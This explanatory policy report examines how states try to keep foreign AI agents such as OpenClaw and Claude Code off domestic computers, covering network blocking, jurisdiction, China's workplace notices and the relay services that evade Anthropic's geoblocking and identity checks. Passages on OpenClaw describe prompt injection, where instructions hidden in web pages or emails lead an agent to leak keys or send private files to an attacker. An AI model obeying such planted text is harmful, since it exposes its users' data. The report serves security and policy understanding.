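# Can governments stop foreign AI agents from operating on domestic computers? Policy options and their limits

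## How a foreign AI agent reaches a domestic computer, and where a state can intervene

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as running commands, editing files or using websites, to complete a task. Besides producing text for someone to read, as a chatbot does, an agent can rename files, send an email or pay a bill. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a law article on the European Union's AI Act, stresses that agents act over long periods "with only limited or intermittent human oversight".

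Few countries have companies that build leading AI models, so in most of the world an agent on an office computer probably depends on a foreign company. Some governments object. Chinese authorities have banned OpenClaw, an open-source agent, from state offices, and the United States is debating Kimi Claw, an agent that the Chinese company Moonshot AI offers as a cloud service.

How well such measures work depends on where the agent's parts are located. A state can give orders to its own internet providers, employers and shops. It has much less control over a server in another country, and almost none over a file that thousands of people have already copied.

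### One task, step by step

Suppose an accountant asks an agent on an office laptop to reconcile the March invoices with the bank statement. The agent combines a model, which takes in and produces text, with a harness, the program that passes information to the model and uses tools to carry out the actions the model selects. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that without tools, the model can only respond with text.

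Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, goes through the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's agent for programmers. With invoices in place of program code, it runs like this:

1. The harness puts together a prompt, which contains standing instructions, a list of the tools available, the name of the current folder and the accountant's request.
2. The harness sends the prompt to the model.
3. The model returns either a finished answer or a request for an action. Here it returns a command to list the files in the invoice folder.
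4. The harness runs that command on the laptop.
5. The harness adds the output to the prompt and sends it all to the model again. The model returns the next command, perhaps to open the first invoice.

The cycle stops when the model returns a message for the accountant instead of a command. Bolin notes that one request could lead to hundreds of actions before then.

Codex resends the whole conversation with every request, partly so that the server does not have to keep anything between requests. By the time the agent opens the fortieth invoice, Codex has sent the first invoice's text to the server dozens of times, unless the harness has condensed the conversation to save space.

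The commands also run with the accountant's access. According to Anthropic's guide, its agent can use any command that the user could run, though it needs permission for files outside the working folder. If the accountant can open the payroll records, the agent may be able to as well. Harnesses do have safeguards. Users of Anthropic's agent can require it to ask before every file edit and command, but in recent versions the usual starting mode is an automatic check that blocks risky actions and lets the rest through. Codex confines its own command tool to a sandbox, a restricted area of the machine, but Bolin warns that the sandbox does not cover tools that users add from elsewhere. It's therefore quite possible that no person reads the commands before they run.

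### Four arrangements and where each one crosses the border

The simplest arrangement for an office is a local harness with a foreign hosted model, which stays on its provider's servers and answers over the internet. On every pass, the accountant's laptop sends a prompt containing invoice text abroad, receives commands from the model, and runs them locally. Anthropic's *Data usage* describes this flow for Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, which runs on the user's machine and sends prompts and model outputs over the network in encrypted form. An internet provider can see that the laptop is connected to the model's server but can't read what they exchange.

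With a cloud-hosted agent, the harness also runs in a foreign data centre, so the individual steps of the loop don't have to cross the border. The accountant's request, the material for the job and the result still cross it. Anthropic also offers its agent in this form, copying the user's code project onto a virtual machine (a simulated computer on a shared server) that Anthropic manages. The accountant might upload the invoices in one batch, or let the agent log in to the firm's online bookkeeping service and fetch them. If the bookkeeping service also runs abroad, the invoices can travel from one foreign server to another without touching a domestic network.

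A firm can also run the whole agent on its own computers. Some developers publish open weights, the parameters of a model, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it without the developer. The weights and the harness cross the border once, when the firm downloads them, and the whole loop can then run offline. Moving from a foreign hosted model to a local one may take little more than a change of settings. Codex users, for example, can point the harness at any server that offers the same interface. The foreign developer of a local model doesn't bill the firm or send commands to its computers. The firm still has to trust how the model was trained, since a model can have flaws or deliberately planted behaviour wherever it runs.

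When an agent enters a computer without permission, the attacker controls the harness and picks the model. The harness uses a software flaw or a stolen password to run commands on the victim's computer. The incoming commands and outgoing files may cross the border, but the attacker can rent a server in the victim's country so that the connection to the victim's computer looks domestic. The model may run in a third country or on the attacker's own hardware, and the victim often can't tell where it is.

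### What makes an agent foreign

An agent can be called foreign because of who developed it, which company owns it, where its servers are, or which state's law governs the company that runs it. An agent is often foreign in some of these senses but not others, though people tend to treat them as the same.

*The National Security Internet* (Chander 2026) reports that the French cybersecurity agency requires companies supplying cloud services to government agencies and operators of vital services to be immune from non-EU law. An American company fails this requirement even if its data centre is near Paris, because American law still applies to the company. In 2021 the French finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, proposed that Google and Microsoft license their technology to French companies. The resulting cloud would use technology developed by an American company, but it would be French-owned,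 located in France and subject to French law.

The United States took a similar view of TikTok, the video app. Its Chinese parent company offered to keep American users' data on servers in the United States, but Congress passed a law about the app's ownership instead. Chander calls the new demand for local servers controlled by local companies "data localization squared."

Agents are harder to classify as foreign or domestic because the harness and the model can come from different places. A firm in Madrid could use OpenClaw with a Chinese open-weight model on a server in Ireland that it rents from an American company. A ban on Chinese AI may or may not cover this setup, depending on which test it applies. The tests also address different concerns. Server location determines which networks the data passes through, while ownership and controlling law determine who can force the operator to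 hand the data over. The developer's identity matters most for what someone may have built into the product, and it is the only foreign element left when a firm runs the weights on its own machine.

### The control points

A control point is a place where a state can intervene. *A Survey of Worldwide Censorship Techniques* (Hall, Aaron and colleagues, 2023) lists those that governments use against web traffic, including international gateways, internet providers, institutions such as employers and schools, online services, and personal devices. Agents add a few more control points, including their development and any installation and payment they may require from users.

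| Control point | Local harness, foreign hosted model | Cloud-hosted agent abroad | Open-weight model at home | Agent that enters without permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes, but abroad | Yes, but abroad | Only before publication | Only if the attacker uses a hosted model |
| Hosting company | Yes, usually abroad | Yes, abroad | None if the firm owns the hardware | Yes, wherever the attacker rents servers |
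| App store or download site | At installation | Only if the agent comes as an app | At download | None |
| Payment service | For paid plans | For paid plans | Rarely | For the attacker's rentals |
| Network | On every pass of the loop | When the user connects or the agent acts on a domestic machine | At download | If someone recognises the traffic |
| Device | Yes | Little, if the agent works through online accounts | Yes | Through security software |
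| Employer or user | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only by securing the machine |

The provider of a hosted model has the most effective control over it, because it can close an account or refuse service to everyone who appears to be in a given country (geoblocking). Users can still get around these controls through relay services, which Chinese users call "transfer stations". These services buy access where the provider allows it and resell it where the provider doesn't. A state that wants a foreign provider to cut off its residents also has to persuade or pressure a company outside its territory.

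Hall and colleagues note that governments often intervene through internet providers, which are easy to identify and usually fall clearly under the government's jurisdiction. They are more doubtful about controls on personal devices, which are hard to scale and easy for users to evade unless the software is installed before sale and hard to change. This is a problem for any policy on open-weight models, because once a model has been downloaded, a state has little to act on except the device and the people responsible for it. Employers can inspect their own laptops, and the state is a large employer, so a ban is easier to enforce in government offices than in private homes.

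### How network blocking works

A local harness has to reach a small number of known servers. Anthropic's *Enterprise network configuration*, written for companies that need to allow the traffic through their firewalls, lists one domain name for model requests, two for logging in and a handful for downloads and extras. A government could use the same list to block the traffic, and would have three main ways to do it.

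A state can block a server by its domain name. Before connecting, the laptop looks up that name in the domain name system (DNS) to get a numerical address, usually through a machine belonging to its internet provider. The state can order the provider to return a false address or none. This is cheap to implement, but users can get round it by choosing another lookup service or a virtual private network (VPN), which carries their traffic through a server elsewhere. The Internet Society's *Perspectives on Internet Content Blocking* (2025) makes this point and warns that users in a hurry to regain access may pick tools with poor security. The Internet Society is a nonprofit that campaigns against blocking, but the more neutral survey by Hall and colleagues supports much of its case on ease of evasion. A state can try to stop users from switching lookup services by giving orders to the large public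 ones as well. The Internet Society's *Mandated DNS Blocking* (2025) objects that these services operate across many countries, so the orders also affect users outside the state.

Blocking by address is less precise and harder to avoid. The provider discards all traffic bound for a given numerical address, whatever program sent it. Hall and colleagues call the method extremely effective because users can escape it only by routing traffic through another destination. They put the practical limit at a few thousand addresses, since routers have little room for blocking entries.

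The third method relies on a gap in encryption. When a laptop opens an encrypted connection, its first message usually gives the server's name in readable form, so that a machine hosting many sites can present the right certificate. Equipment on the network can read that name and cut the connection. Hall and colleagues found that states including China, Iran, South Korea and Turkey do this widely. The gap is closing because *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, a standard that Rescorla, Oku and colleagues published through the Internet Engineering Task Force in March 2026, encrypts the whole opening message. China responded to an earlier version in 2020 by blocking every connection that used it, including harmless ones. Any state can do the same, but it will block more ordinary traffic as adoption of the standard grows.

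Blocking addresses causes the worst overblocking (the loss of lawful services along with the target), because cloud companies put many customers behind the same address. In December 2024, a Barcelona court ordered internet providers in Spain to block addresses associated with pirate streams of LALIGA, the country's top football league. The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), a nonprofit that measures censorship, compared connections from Spain with connections from Frankfurt between January and June 2026. OONI's *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain* reports that during most broadcasts, blocking 4 to 20 addresses within an hour affected more than 400,000 domains. Over the whole period, the blocks affected about 554,500 of the 9.2 million domains tested, including the Australian Senate's. Blocking a single address belonging to Squarespace,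 which hosts websites for small businesses, affected 18,592 domains. OONI began matching domains to addresses only in May, so the figures for earlier months are estimates, though probably of the right order of magnitude.

Whether an AI agent would cause the same trouble depends on how its provider hosts the model. Anthropic's *IP addresses* lists two fixed ranges for incoming connections under IPv4, the older and more common address system, with about 1,500 addresses in all. A state could block those with little damage to anyone else. But customers can also use Anthropic's models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which sends their requests to those companies' clouds. To block these requests on the network, a state would have to single out AI traffic within services that much of its own economy probably relies on.

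The owner of a domestic service can also block a cloud-hosted agent, because the agent has to connect from its own servers to the accounts it works on. Some companies already allow only approved IP addresses to access their code repositories, and Anthropic tells them that they must add its servers' addresses to the list before its web agent can connect.

### Making a rule and enforcing it

International law separates a state's power to make rules from its power to enforce them. A state's rules can cover acts abroad, for instance those that have effects at home, but the state can generally enforce them only on its own territory. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. A regulator in Madrid can declare that a developer in California has broken Spanish law,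 but it can't send officers to California to search the office or switch off the servers unless the United States agrees.

The EU's AI Act makes full use of the first power. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, it binds companies that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are headquartered, and it also covers systems whose output people use inside the EU. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but most of its duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, and many agents are not in that class. The EU has also postponed those duties to December 2027 for some types of system and August 2028 for others.

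To enforce a rule against a foreign company, a state needs leverage over it, such as a local subsidiary, a local bank account, or customers the company doesn't want to lose. The EU's AI Act tries to create this leverage by requiring many foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU. Without leverage over the company itself, a state can order domestic app stores, payment firms and internet providers to stop dealing with it. The state may have no leverage over a developer who gives model weights away and sells nothing in the country. People who break into computers from abroad are already committing a crime under the law of the victim's country, but they are hard to arrest.

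### Why states worry

Data leaving the country is the most immediate concern. An agent reads what its task requires and often much more, and if the model is hosted, that material ends up on the provider's servers. Anthropic, for example, keeps commercial customers' data for 30 days by default and offers some of them an option with no storage. It keeps data for five years from consumers who let it use their data to improve its models.

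Data stored by a company can be subject to compelled access, a state's legal power to make a company under its jurisdiction hand over data or cooperate with its agencies. American officials most often cite China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 as an example. Harrell (2025), in *Managing the Risks of China’s Access to U.S. Data*, quotes its requirement that companies and citizens "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts in accordance with law", and writes that this appears to authorise the government to compel companies to help gather intelligence. The law does not require a court order for this duty to apply. A separate rule from 2021 gives Chinese companies 48 hours to report newly discovered software flaws to a ministry, which could give state hackers time to exploit a flaw before anyone repairs it.

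The American counterpart is the CLOUD Act of 2018, which grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft kept in Ireland. It requires a communications or cloud provider under US jurisdiction to produce data in its possession, custody or control when it receives a valid order, even if the server is in another country. For the content of messages, this normally means a warrant, which a judge grants on evidence of a crime and the provider can contest in court. The Chinese law has no equivalent safeguard. The CLOUD Act is also narrower because it covers only data that a company holds, so a provider that stores nothing has little to hand over, whereas the Chinese law's general duty to "assist" could extend to active help. These differences may not reassure a government in Paris or Delhi, since under either law a foreign authority can obtain its citizens' data without asking it first. The United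 States also has surveillance powers beyond the CLOUD Act. Chander traces much of the current distrust to 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the scale of US surveillance abroad.

It is harder to establish how often governments use companies in this way. Harrell reviewed a public list of major cyber incidents since 2006 and found none in which Beijing clearly relied on a large international Chinese technology company for its hacking. The list isn't conclusive, because some details remain secret. Beijing also has a reason to hold back, since Chinese companies would lose their foreign markets if they were exposed. Harrell thinks this restraint might weaken once their products are hard to remove. Chander, by contrast, argues that barriers against foreign companies give poor protection when a foreign government can hack its targets or buy the data.

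Agents differ most from ordinary apps in their use of remote commands. Concern about foreign software has long centred on updates, which let a supplier change a program after the customer has installed it. Harrell gives the example of an accident in July 2024, when a faulty update from the American security firm CrowdStrike probably caused between $5 billion and $10 billion in damage. An agent's harness may receive updates too, but it can do something new without one, because every reply from the model can contain a command, which the harness will run if the permission settings allow. In principle, a provider acting under orders could change the replies sent to a single customer. This is an inference from the design, and it applies equally to American and Chinese providers.

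Depending on a foreign provider is risky even without spying. A firm that uses a foreign hosted model for bookkeeping loses that help if the provider withdraws it, by choice or at its government's insistence. China has been trying to reduce this kind of dependence for years, and in 2022 it reportedly told state-owned companies in sectors such as finance and energy to replace foreign software by the end of 2027. Harrell notes that the EU considered limiting foreign ownership of some cloud services in 2023 but dropped the proposed limits the following year. Open weights reduce the problem because a firm can keep running a copy on its own hardware after the provider withdraws, but it may never get the next version.

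## OpenClaw in China: banning an open-source agent from state offices

Open weights let a firm keep running a model without the company that made it, and OpenClaw lets a firm do the same with a harness. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released OpenClaw in November 2025 as open-source software, which anyone may download, copy and change. A user installs it on a computer, connects it to a model and gives it jobs through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or WeChat. It can then clear an inbox or book a restaurant while the user is away.

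OpenClaw runs the same loop as the agent in the accountant's case, as China Briefing's *China Agentic AI OpenClaw Boom* (2026) explains, but it has no model of its own. According to a beginner's guide from Tsinghua University Press, it works with models such as GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek, and with models that run on the user's own hardware.

How foreign OpenClaw is therefore depends mostly on the model it uses. A clerk in Shanghai who pairs it with Claude sends the text of office files to an American company, while a clerk whose office runs a DeepSeek model on its own server can keep that text in the building. There is also no OpenClaw company for China to pressure. Steinberger has since joined OpenAI, according to a column in the Taipei Times (2026), but neither he nor OpenAI can switch off the copies already in China.

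### Access and security record

OpenClaw needs extensive access to a user's computer and accounts to be useful. *OpenClaw安全性风险全链路分析及提示*, a Chinese security analysis, lists full permissions over the computer's files, the user's passwords and API keys (the codes that let a program use an online service), and the browser's history and cookies. It counts at least 110 flaws disclosed by 28 February 2026, three of which had working attack code available publicly. It also cites the security company SecurityScorecard, which counted more than 135,000 installations that anyone on the internet could detect.

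Many of those installations may not have required a login. OpenClaw's gateway, which passes messages between the chat app, the model and the tools, did not require one by default, according to UCAS's *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查*, a checklist from the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. Anyone who could reach an unprotected gateway over the network could operate the agent. Versions before 2026.1.29 had another flaw, which let a malicious website take over an agent without any action by the user. WASOC's *OpenClaw Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026), an advisory from the Western Australian government's security centre, rates this flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity.

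The add-ons, called skills, were another problem. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that researchers found more than 230 harmful skills within a week, many disguised as tools for cryptocurrency trading or social media.

Updates can fix flaws like these, but one weakness comes from the design. An agent that reads web pages and emails takes in text from strangers, and its model can follow an instruction hidden in that text as if it came from the user. This is called prompt injection. If the agent can also read private files and send messages, a single planted sentence may be enough to make it send those files to an attacker.

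### February and March 2026

China's industry ministry runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVDB), which collects reports of software flaws. On 5 February the NVDB warned that OpenClaw was open to attacks and data leaks in its default setup or when badly configured, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). The warning didn't slow adoption much. In early March nearly a thousand people reportedly queued at Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have engineers install the agent for free, according to The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns*. China Policy's *China's OpenClaw boom* cites reports that China had overtaken the United States in users.

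On 10 March CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, issued its own alert. According to *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw* (Liao and Chen, 2026), CNCERT warned that hidden instructions in a web page could trick the agent into leaking the system's keys, that the agent could misunderstand a request and delete important emails, and that some plugins stole passwords.

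Bloomberg reported the next day that state bodies had "in recent days" received notices against installing OpenClaw. The central bank held its annual technology conference the same day and, according to Jiang (2026) in *Lenders unveil own OpenClaw AI versions*, called for the "active, prudent, safe and orderly" use of AI in finance. Some press accounts count these remarks as another warning, though the reported wording is about AI in general.

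A few days later, the National Internet Finance Association, an industry body backed by the central bank, warned the financial sector about OpenClaw itself. *China Internet Finance Body Urges Caution on OpenClaw Use in Financial Sector* (Du, 2026) reports the association's concern that an agent could pass credit records or loan documents to third parties when it calls an outside model. By then, regulators had also sent some banks alerts telling departments to update the software and close its security holes, according to the gmt8press newswire item *Banks have received risk alerts from regulatory agencies about "lobster" risks* (2026).

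By 12 March NVDB had published fuller advice, a list of "six dos and six don'ts", and the news site Huanqiu carried the text in *工信部:使用“龙虾”“六要六不要”!* (2026). The list advises offices to run OpenClaw on a separate part of the network, give it only the permissions the job requires, keep complete logs, and allow no unapproved OpenClaw terminals on internal networks. On 22 March CNCERT and an industry association added guidelines for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers. gmt8press' *National Internet Emergency Response Center and others release OpenClaw security best practices* (2026) reports that the guidelines advise ordinary users to install OpenClaw on a dedicated device or a virtual machine, not on their everyday office computers.

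### Who the notices covered

China's so-called OpenClaw ban is a set of internal notices that the government has not published. Nearly everything known about them comes from Bloomberg's anonymous sources. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) carries their account in full. The industry ministry and the commission that oversees state-owned companies did not reply to Bloomberg's questions.

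The notices went to government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, and they differed in strictness:

- Some warned against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Several recipients also had to tell their superiors if they had already installed it, so that someone could check the machine and perhaps remove the program.
- Some banned certain employees, at state banks and some agencies among others, from installing it on office computers and on personal phones that used the company's network.
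- Others only required approval before use.

Only one unnamed source told Bloomberg that the ban also applied to the families of military personnel, so that claim is much less certain than the rest.

Private companies and ordinary citizens could still use OpenClaw, and so, apparently, could part of the financial sector. Teams at some brokerages were trying it out for research and reports. Bankers told Liao and Chen that their internal networks already restricted such agents, in which case the notices changed little for them.

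### Subsidies and official use

Meanwhile, some local governments were proposing to subsidize use of the same program. Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, published draft measures for public comment, *深圳市龙岗区支持OpenClaw&OPC发展的若干措施*. (OPC stands for "one-person company", a business that one founder runs with the help of AI.) The draft offered to cover up to 40% of a company's spending on buying or building an OpenClaw system, to a maximum of 2 million yuan (about $289,000) a year. It also offered awards for model projects in several fields, including government services. A high-tech zone in Wuxi drafted 12 measures worth up to 5 million yuan per recipient.

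The weekend before Bloomberg's report, Futian, another Shenzhen district, launched a localised version of OpenClaw in its own offices, where staff call it "Government Lobster". According to China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026), the agent checks the documents of people who want to change a health permit and drafts an opinion for officials within minutes. Applicants used to wait up to a full working day. The supplier's chief scientist is a main source for the article, so it may somewhat overstate the gains. The agent runs on the government's external network, which in China handles unclassified business.

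Some of this is because officials want different things. Security agencies get blamed for leaks, while local leaders want growth and jobs and like to look modern. An official in an eastern province told Nikkei Asia that many of the local schemes were following the trend, and that officials who didn't keep bringing up AI risked looking behind the times (*OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China's local governments*). China Policy found no unified central policy and thought Beijing was tacitly letting local governments experiment.

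But the restrictions are fairly consistent in separating agents that employees install themselves from those their institution has approved. An employee who installs OpenClaw on a bank computer can connect it to any model, add any skill and leave the gateway open, and the bank may not find out until something goes wrong. Futian's version comes from a known supplier and runs in a chosen place on the network. NVDB's advice also forbids unapproved terminals on internal networks and explains how to run approved ones. Two state banks have their own agents. Agricultural Bank of China revealed in March that it had ABCClaw for lending work, and Jiang reports that Postal Savings Bank built PSBC-Claw on a different open-source framework, openJiuwen.

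The promotion also made commercial sense because an agent calls its model many times for each job, and model companies charge for those calls. Nikkei Asia notes that Chinese companies' versions of OpenClaw use Chinese models, so the data stays on domestic servers or on the user's machine. Installing these versions therefore brings business to Chinese model companies.

In public, Chinese officials seemed less concerned about OpenClaw's foreign origin than about its security. Bloomberg suggested that Beijing also feared losing control of an important technology, and noted its long-standing worry about foreign interest in Chinese data. Yet NVDB told users to download the latest version from OpenClaw's official channels and to avoid third-party copies. It probably wouldn't have done so if its main worry had been that Steinberger or his contributors had planted something in the code. In July,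 by contrast, the authorities warned about Claude Code and alleged that it contained a "backdoor", as Chow (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*.

### The workplace ban as a policy option

A workplace ban avoids most of the difficulties of acting against a foreign developer, because the state is acting as an employer and its staff have to follow its instructions. It doesn't need Steinberger's cooperation or a court order, and it doesn't have to block a website that private programmers rely on.

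An employer can also look for the program. Okta's *Detecting OpenClaw at Sign-In* (2026) explains how the company's login software can inspect a computer each time an employee signs in. Administrators can have it search for installed apps, running processes, files in the usual folders and open ports (numbered entry points for network connections). OpenClaw's gateway uses port 18789 by default, so a simple scan may find an installation that still uses that port. Okta sells this software, but the checks are standard. The employer can also block the servers of foreign models at the office firewall, prevent staff from installing programs, and discipline anyone who evades these controls.

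These checks work best on machines that the employer manages. The University of Helsinki's ban on OpenClaw in May 2026 applied only to centrally managed devices (University of Helsinki help desk notice, 2026). The Chinese notices also covered personal phones on the company's network. An employer can filter those phones' traffic but usually can't inspect the phones themselves, and an employee can avoid the filter by switching to mobile data. A ban that covered soldiers' families would be even harder to enforce, because the army has authority over the soldier but little ability to monitor the family's laptop.

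An employee can also get around the ban without installing anything at work. OpenClaw accepts instructions by chat message, so a clerk could run it at home, paste in a paragraph from an office document and get the finished work back on a phone. With a cloud-hosted version such as Moonshot AI's Kimi Claw, the clerk wouldn't even need a home computer. The employer's best defences are controls on copying documents out and rules about what staff may share, both of which it would need even without OpenClaw.

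A ban also has to define what counts as OpenClaw. Because the code is open, anyone can rename the program, move its files and change its port, and a check that looks for the usual names will miss it. The project had already had two other names, Clawdbot and Moltbot. Helsinki's rule tries to address this by also covering "similar personal autonomous agent platforms". Bloomberg's sources spoke of "related apps", but it isn't clear whether the notices covered Chinese products built on OpenClaw, such as MiniMax's MaxClaw or Tencent's QClaw.

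Exempting those products would keep more data in China but might not make the computers safer. Qihoo 360, a large Chinese security company, accidentally shipped a private encryption key in the installer for its OpenClaw-based assistant. OECD's *Chinese AI Security Firm Leaks SSL Private Key in OpenClaw-Based Product* (2026) records that attackers could have used the key to intercept and alter users' communications.

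### Compliance and later use

There is no public data on how many state employees had installed OpenClaw, how many removed it or whether anyone was punished. The closest thing to evidence of enforcement comes from universities. AcademicJobs' *Multiple Chinese Universities Issue Urgent Bans on OpenClaw AI Agent* reports that more than a dozen issued notices between 9 and 12 March, and that Zhuhai College of Science and Technology ordered immediate removal and scanned for violations. AcademicJobs is a recruitment site and does not report the results of the scans. Sellers on Xianyu, a resale platform, were soon charging about 299 yuan to uninstall the program, but their customers may have been private users who had become worried about it or lost interest.

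Overall use did fall steeply. Huxiu's *龙虾之父，困在了龙虾里* (2026) reports that weekly downloads through npm, a public software library, peaked at more than 1.5 million in mid-March and had returned to their pre-boom level by the end of August. These figures are worldwide, so they don't show how much use changed in China or in its state offices. *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that the United States now has more OpenClaw installations than China, and attributes the decline in China largely to the difficult setup and the cost of paying for model use. Huxiu also reports that Anthropic stopped letting customers use their Claude subscriptions with OpenClaw, which doubled costs for those who switched to paying by use.

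Convenience played a part too. By July, according to 快科技's *可能是史上最火的AI产品 OpenClaw小龙虾热度几乎归零* (2026), Chinese companies were selling agents that came with their own models and were easier to use. Some of these agents have already declined as well. Tencent will close QClaw on 24 December 2026, less than ten months after its launch, and ChinaTechNews' *NetEase Capitalizes on Tencent AI Shutdown as Chinese Desktop Agent Competition Intensifies* (2026) describes a rival's tool for moving QClaw's users across. Even if OpenClaw has disappeared from state offices, the notices may be only part of the reason, since private users they never covered also gave it up.

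## Claude Code in China: restricted by its maker and by the state

Nobody can switch off OpenClaw, but Anthropic has a great deal of control over Claude Code, because the Claude models it was designed around stay on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic refuses to serve anyone in China. The Chinese government hasn't approved Claude for public use either, and a national firewall filters the country's connections to foreign servers.

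Chinese programmers used it anyway. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* (2026) describes academics and engineers at several technology companies who preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code. Test results supported them. According to The Star's *Leaks and backdoors*, American models held the top six places in a ranking of coding ability in June 2026. The fullest account of how people in China got access is Zilan Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (2026), a study published in May. (Tokens are the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure and bill use.)

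### Anthropic's rules and China's rules

Anthropic asks new customers for a phone number, an overseas credit card and a matching billing address. It also bans accounts it suspects are controlled by people in China. WIRED notes that Chinese users often reported sudden suspensions despite having foreign phone numbers and payment methods, which were generally enough to keep a ChatGPT account open.

The rule that matters most to companies dates from 5 September 2025. Until then, a Chinese firm could use Claude through a subsidiary in another country. Anthropic now refuses to serve any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region, wherever the entity operates. A Singapore office owned by a Hangzhou company is therefore barred. *Claude Completely Banned for Chinese Companies*, a Chinese blog post by Data STUDIO, lists military use and the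 copying of models among Anthropic's reasons.

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking selected users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Osawa's *Anthropic’s ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* describes a start-up founder in Beijing who lost access to Claude Code that week but didn't know whether the new check was the cause.

Anthropic's restrictions are terms of service, and breaking them is not necessarily a crime. 新智元's *Anthropic拟全面封禁地下通道* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, argues that a firm that uses Claude through a foreign subsidiary breaks no law in either country, and that Anthropic can at most close the account.

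Chinese law requires anyone who offers an AI service to the public to file it with regulators and pass a security assessment. China has approved no American model, as MacCarthy notes in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026). The requirement applies to the business that offers the service, so it affects a Chinese reseller of Claude much more directly than a programmer who uses Claude at home.

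Regulators had enforced these rules against intermediaries before. Tech Edition (2025) reports that the Chongqing branch of China's internet regulator summoned a local studio and ordered it to disable access to ChatGPT immediately. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reports that a Shanghai campaign whose targets included unregistered AI services had led platforms to remove about 2,700 noncompliant agents of various kinds by June 2025.

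The last barrier is the firewall, which many users get past with a VPN. Qian admits to using one to reach Claude from mainland China through Singapore. In April 2026 Singapore had the highest use of Claude per person in the world, though some of those users were probably in other countries.

### How relay services work

A VPN gets the user past network blocks, but the user still needs an account, a foreign card and perhaps an identity document. A relay service gets around both the blocks and these requirements. Its operator has a server abroad and a pool of Claude accounts. The user connects Claude Code to that server and pays in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. The server forwards each request to Anthropic from one of the pooled accounts and returns the model's reply.

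A request sent through a relay reaches Anthropic from an existing account and a server in a permitted country. The relay's customer never signs up with Anthropic, so the card and identity checks apply to someone else. Anthropic can't enforce its ownership rule against the relay's customers if it can't find out who they are. At the firewall, the connection goes to an obscure foreign server rather than one of Anthropic's published addresses.

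The registration duty still applies because the relay is itself an unregistered AI service. Qian found that most relays went unpunished, but that larger businesses faced a higher risk.

Different people usually handle different parts of the trade. Some supply accounts or phone numbers, or arrange for someone else to pass the identity check. Qian heard in informal conversations that middlemen recruit people in poorer countries to pass it in person. Others operate the relays, and resellers buy from them in bulk and sell to individuals on Taobao, an online marketplace. If Anthropic closes one relay's accounts, the suppliers and customers remain, and a replacement can be running within hours.

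Starting a relay is also cheap. In *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026), an operator told China News Weekly that it took 2,000 to 5,000 yuan (about $290 to $720). The magazine also mentions a factory worker who set one up from a tutorial and whose customers eventually paid in 1,000 to 10,000 yuan a day.

American officials have mostly discussed relays as a tool for distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. In April 2026 the White House warned of "industrial-scale" campaigns by Chinese entities. Anthropic had earlier accused three Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026). Qian doesn't deny that distillation happens but thinks this account leaves out most of the market.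 The customers include students, professors, hobbyists and ordinary software companies, and most of them want a good coding tool at a low price.

### Why it was so cheap

Relays typically charged one yuan for usage that Anthropic bills at one dollar, or about 14% of the official price. Qian puts the usual discount at 70% to 90%. China News Weekly found an advertisement offering Claude at 7% of the official price.

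Part of the discount comes from splitting subscriptions. Anthropic sells some plans at a flat monthly price, and heavy users of these plans get far more than the same money would buy at the pay-per-token rate. An operator can share one plan among many people. One operator told the magazine they had served dozens of people from a single account in a day. Other accounts cost the operator almost nothing because they were bought with stolen credit cards. Qian could not establish how common that is. The operator who had served dozens from one account suspected illegal supply whenever a relay's costs were below a tenth of the official price.

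At these prices, relays competed with Anthropic's own service as well as bypassing its restrictions. Some Chinese customers would probably stay with the relays even if Anthropic sold to them directly.

According to 新智元, large companies seldom used relays, because they did not want to show their code to the operators. Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, cites reports that Ant Group, a Chinese payments company, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had gained access through overseas entities, cloud services and VPNs. Some firms also paid for accounts that employees had opened in their own names.

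### What relay customers risked

A relay operator can read everything that passes through its server. With Claude Code, this includes the customer's code, the commands the agent runs and the corrections the customer makes. These records are useful for training other models. Chinese developers told Qian that some operators earn more from selling the records than from selling access, but Qian could not verify how widespread this was or who was buying them.

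Customers can't be sure which model they are getting. Researchers at CISPA, a German cybersecurity institute, audited 17 relays and found widespread model swapping. Models the relays sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with almost 84% for the real one.

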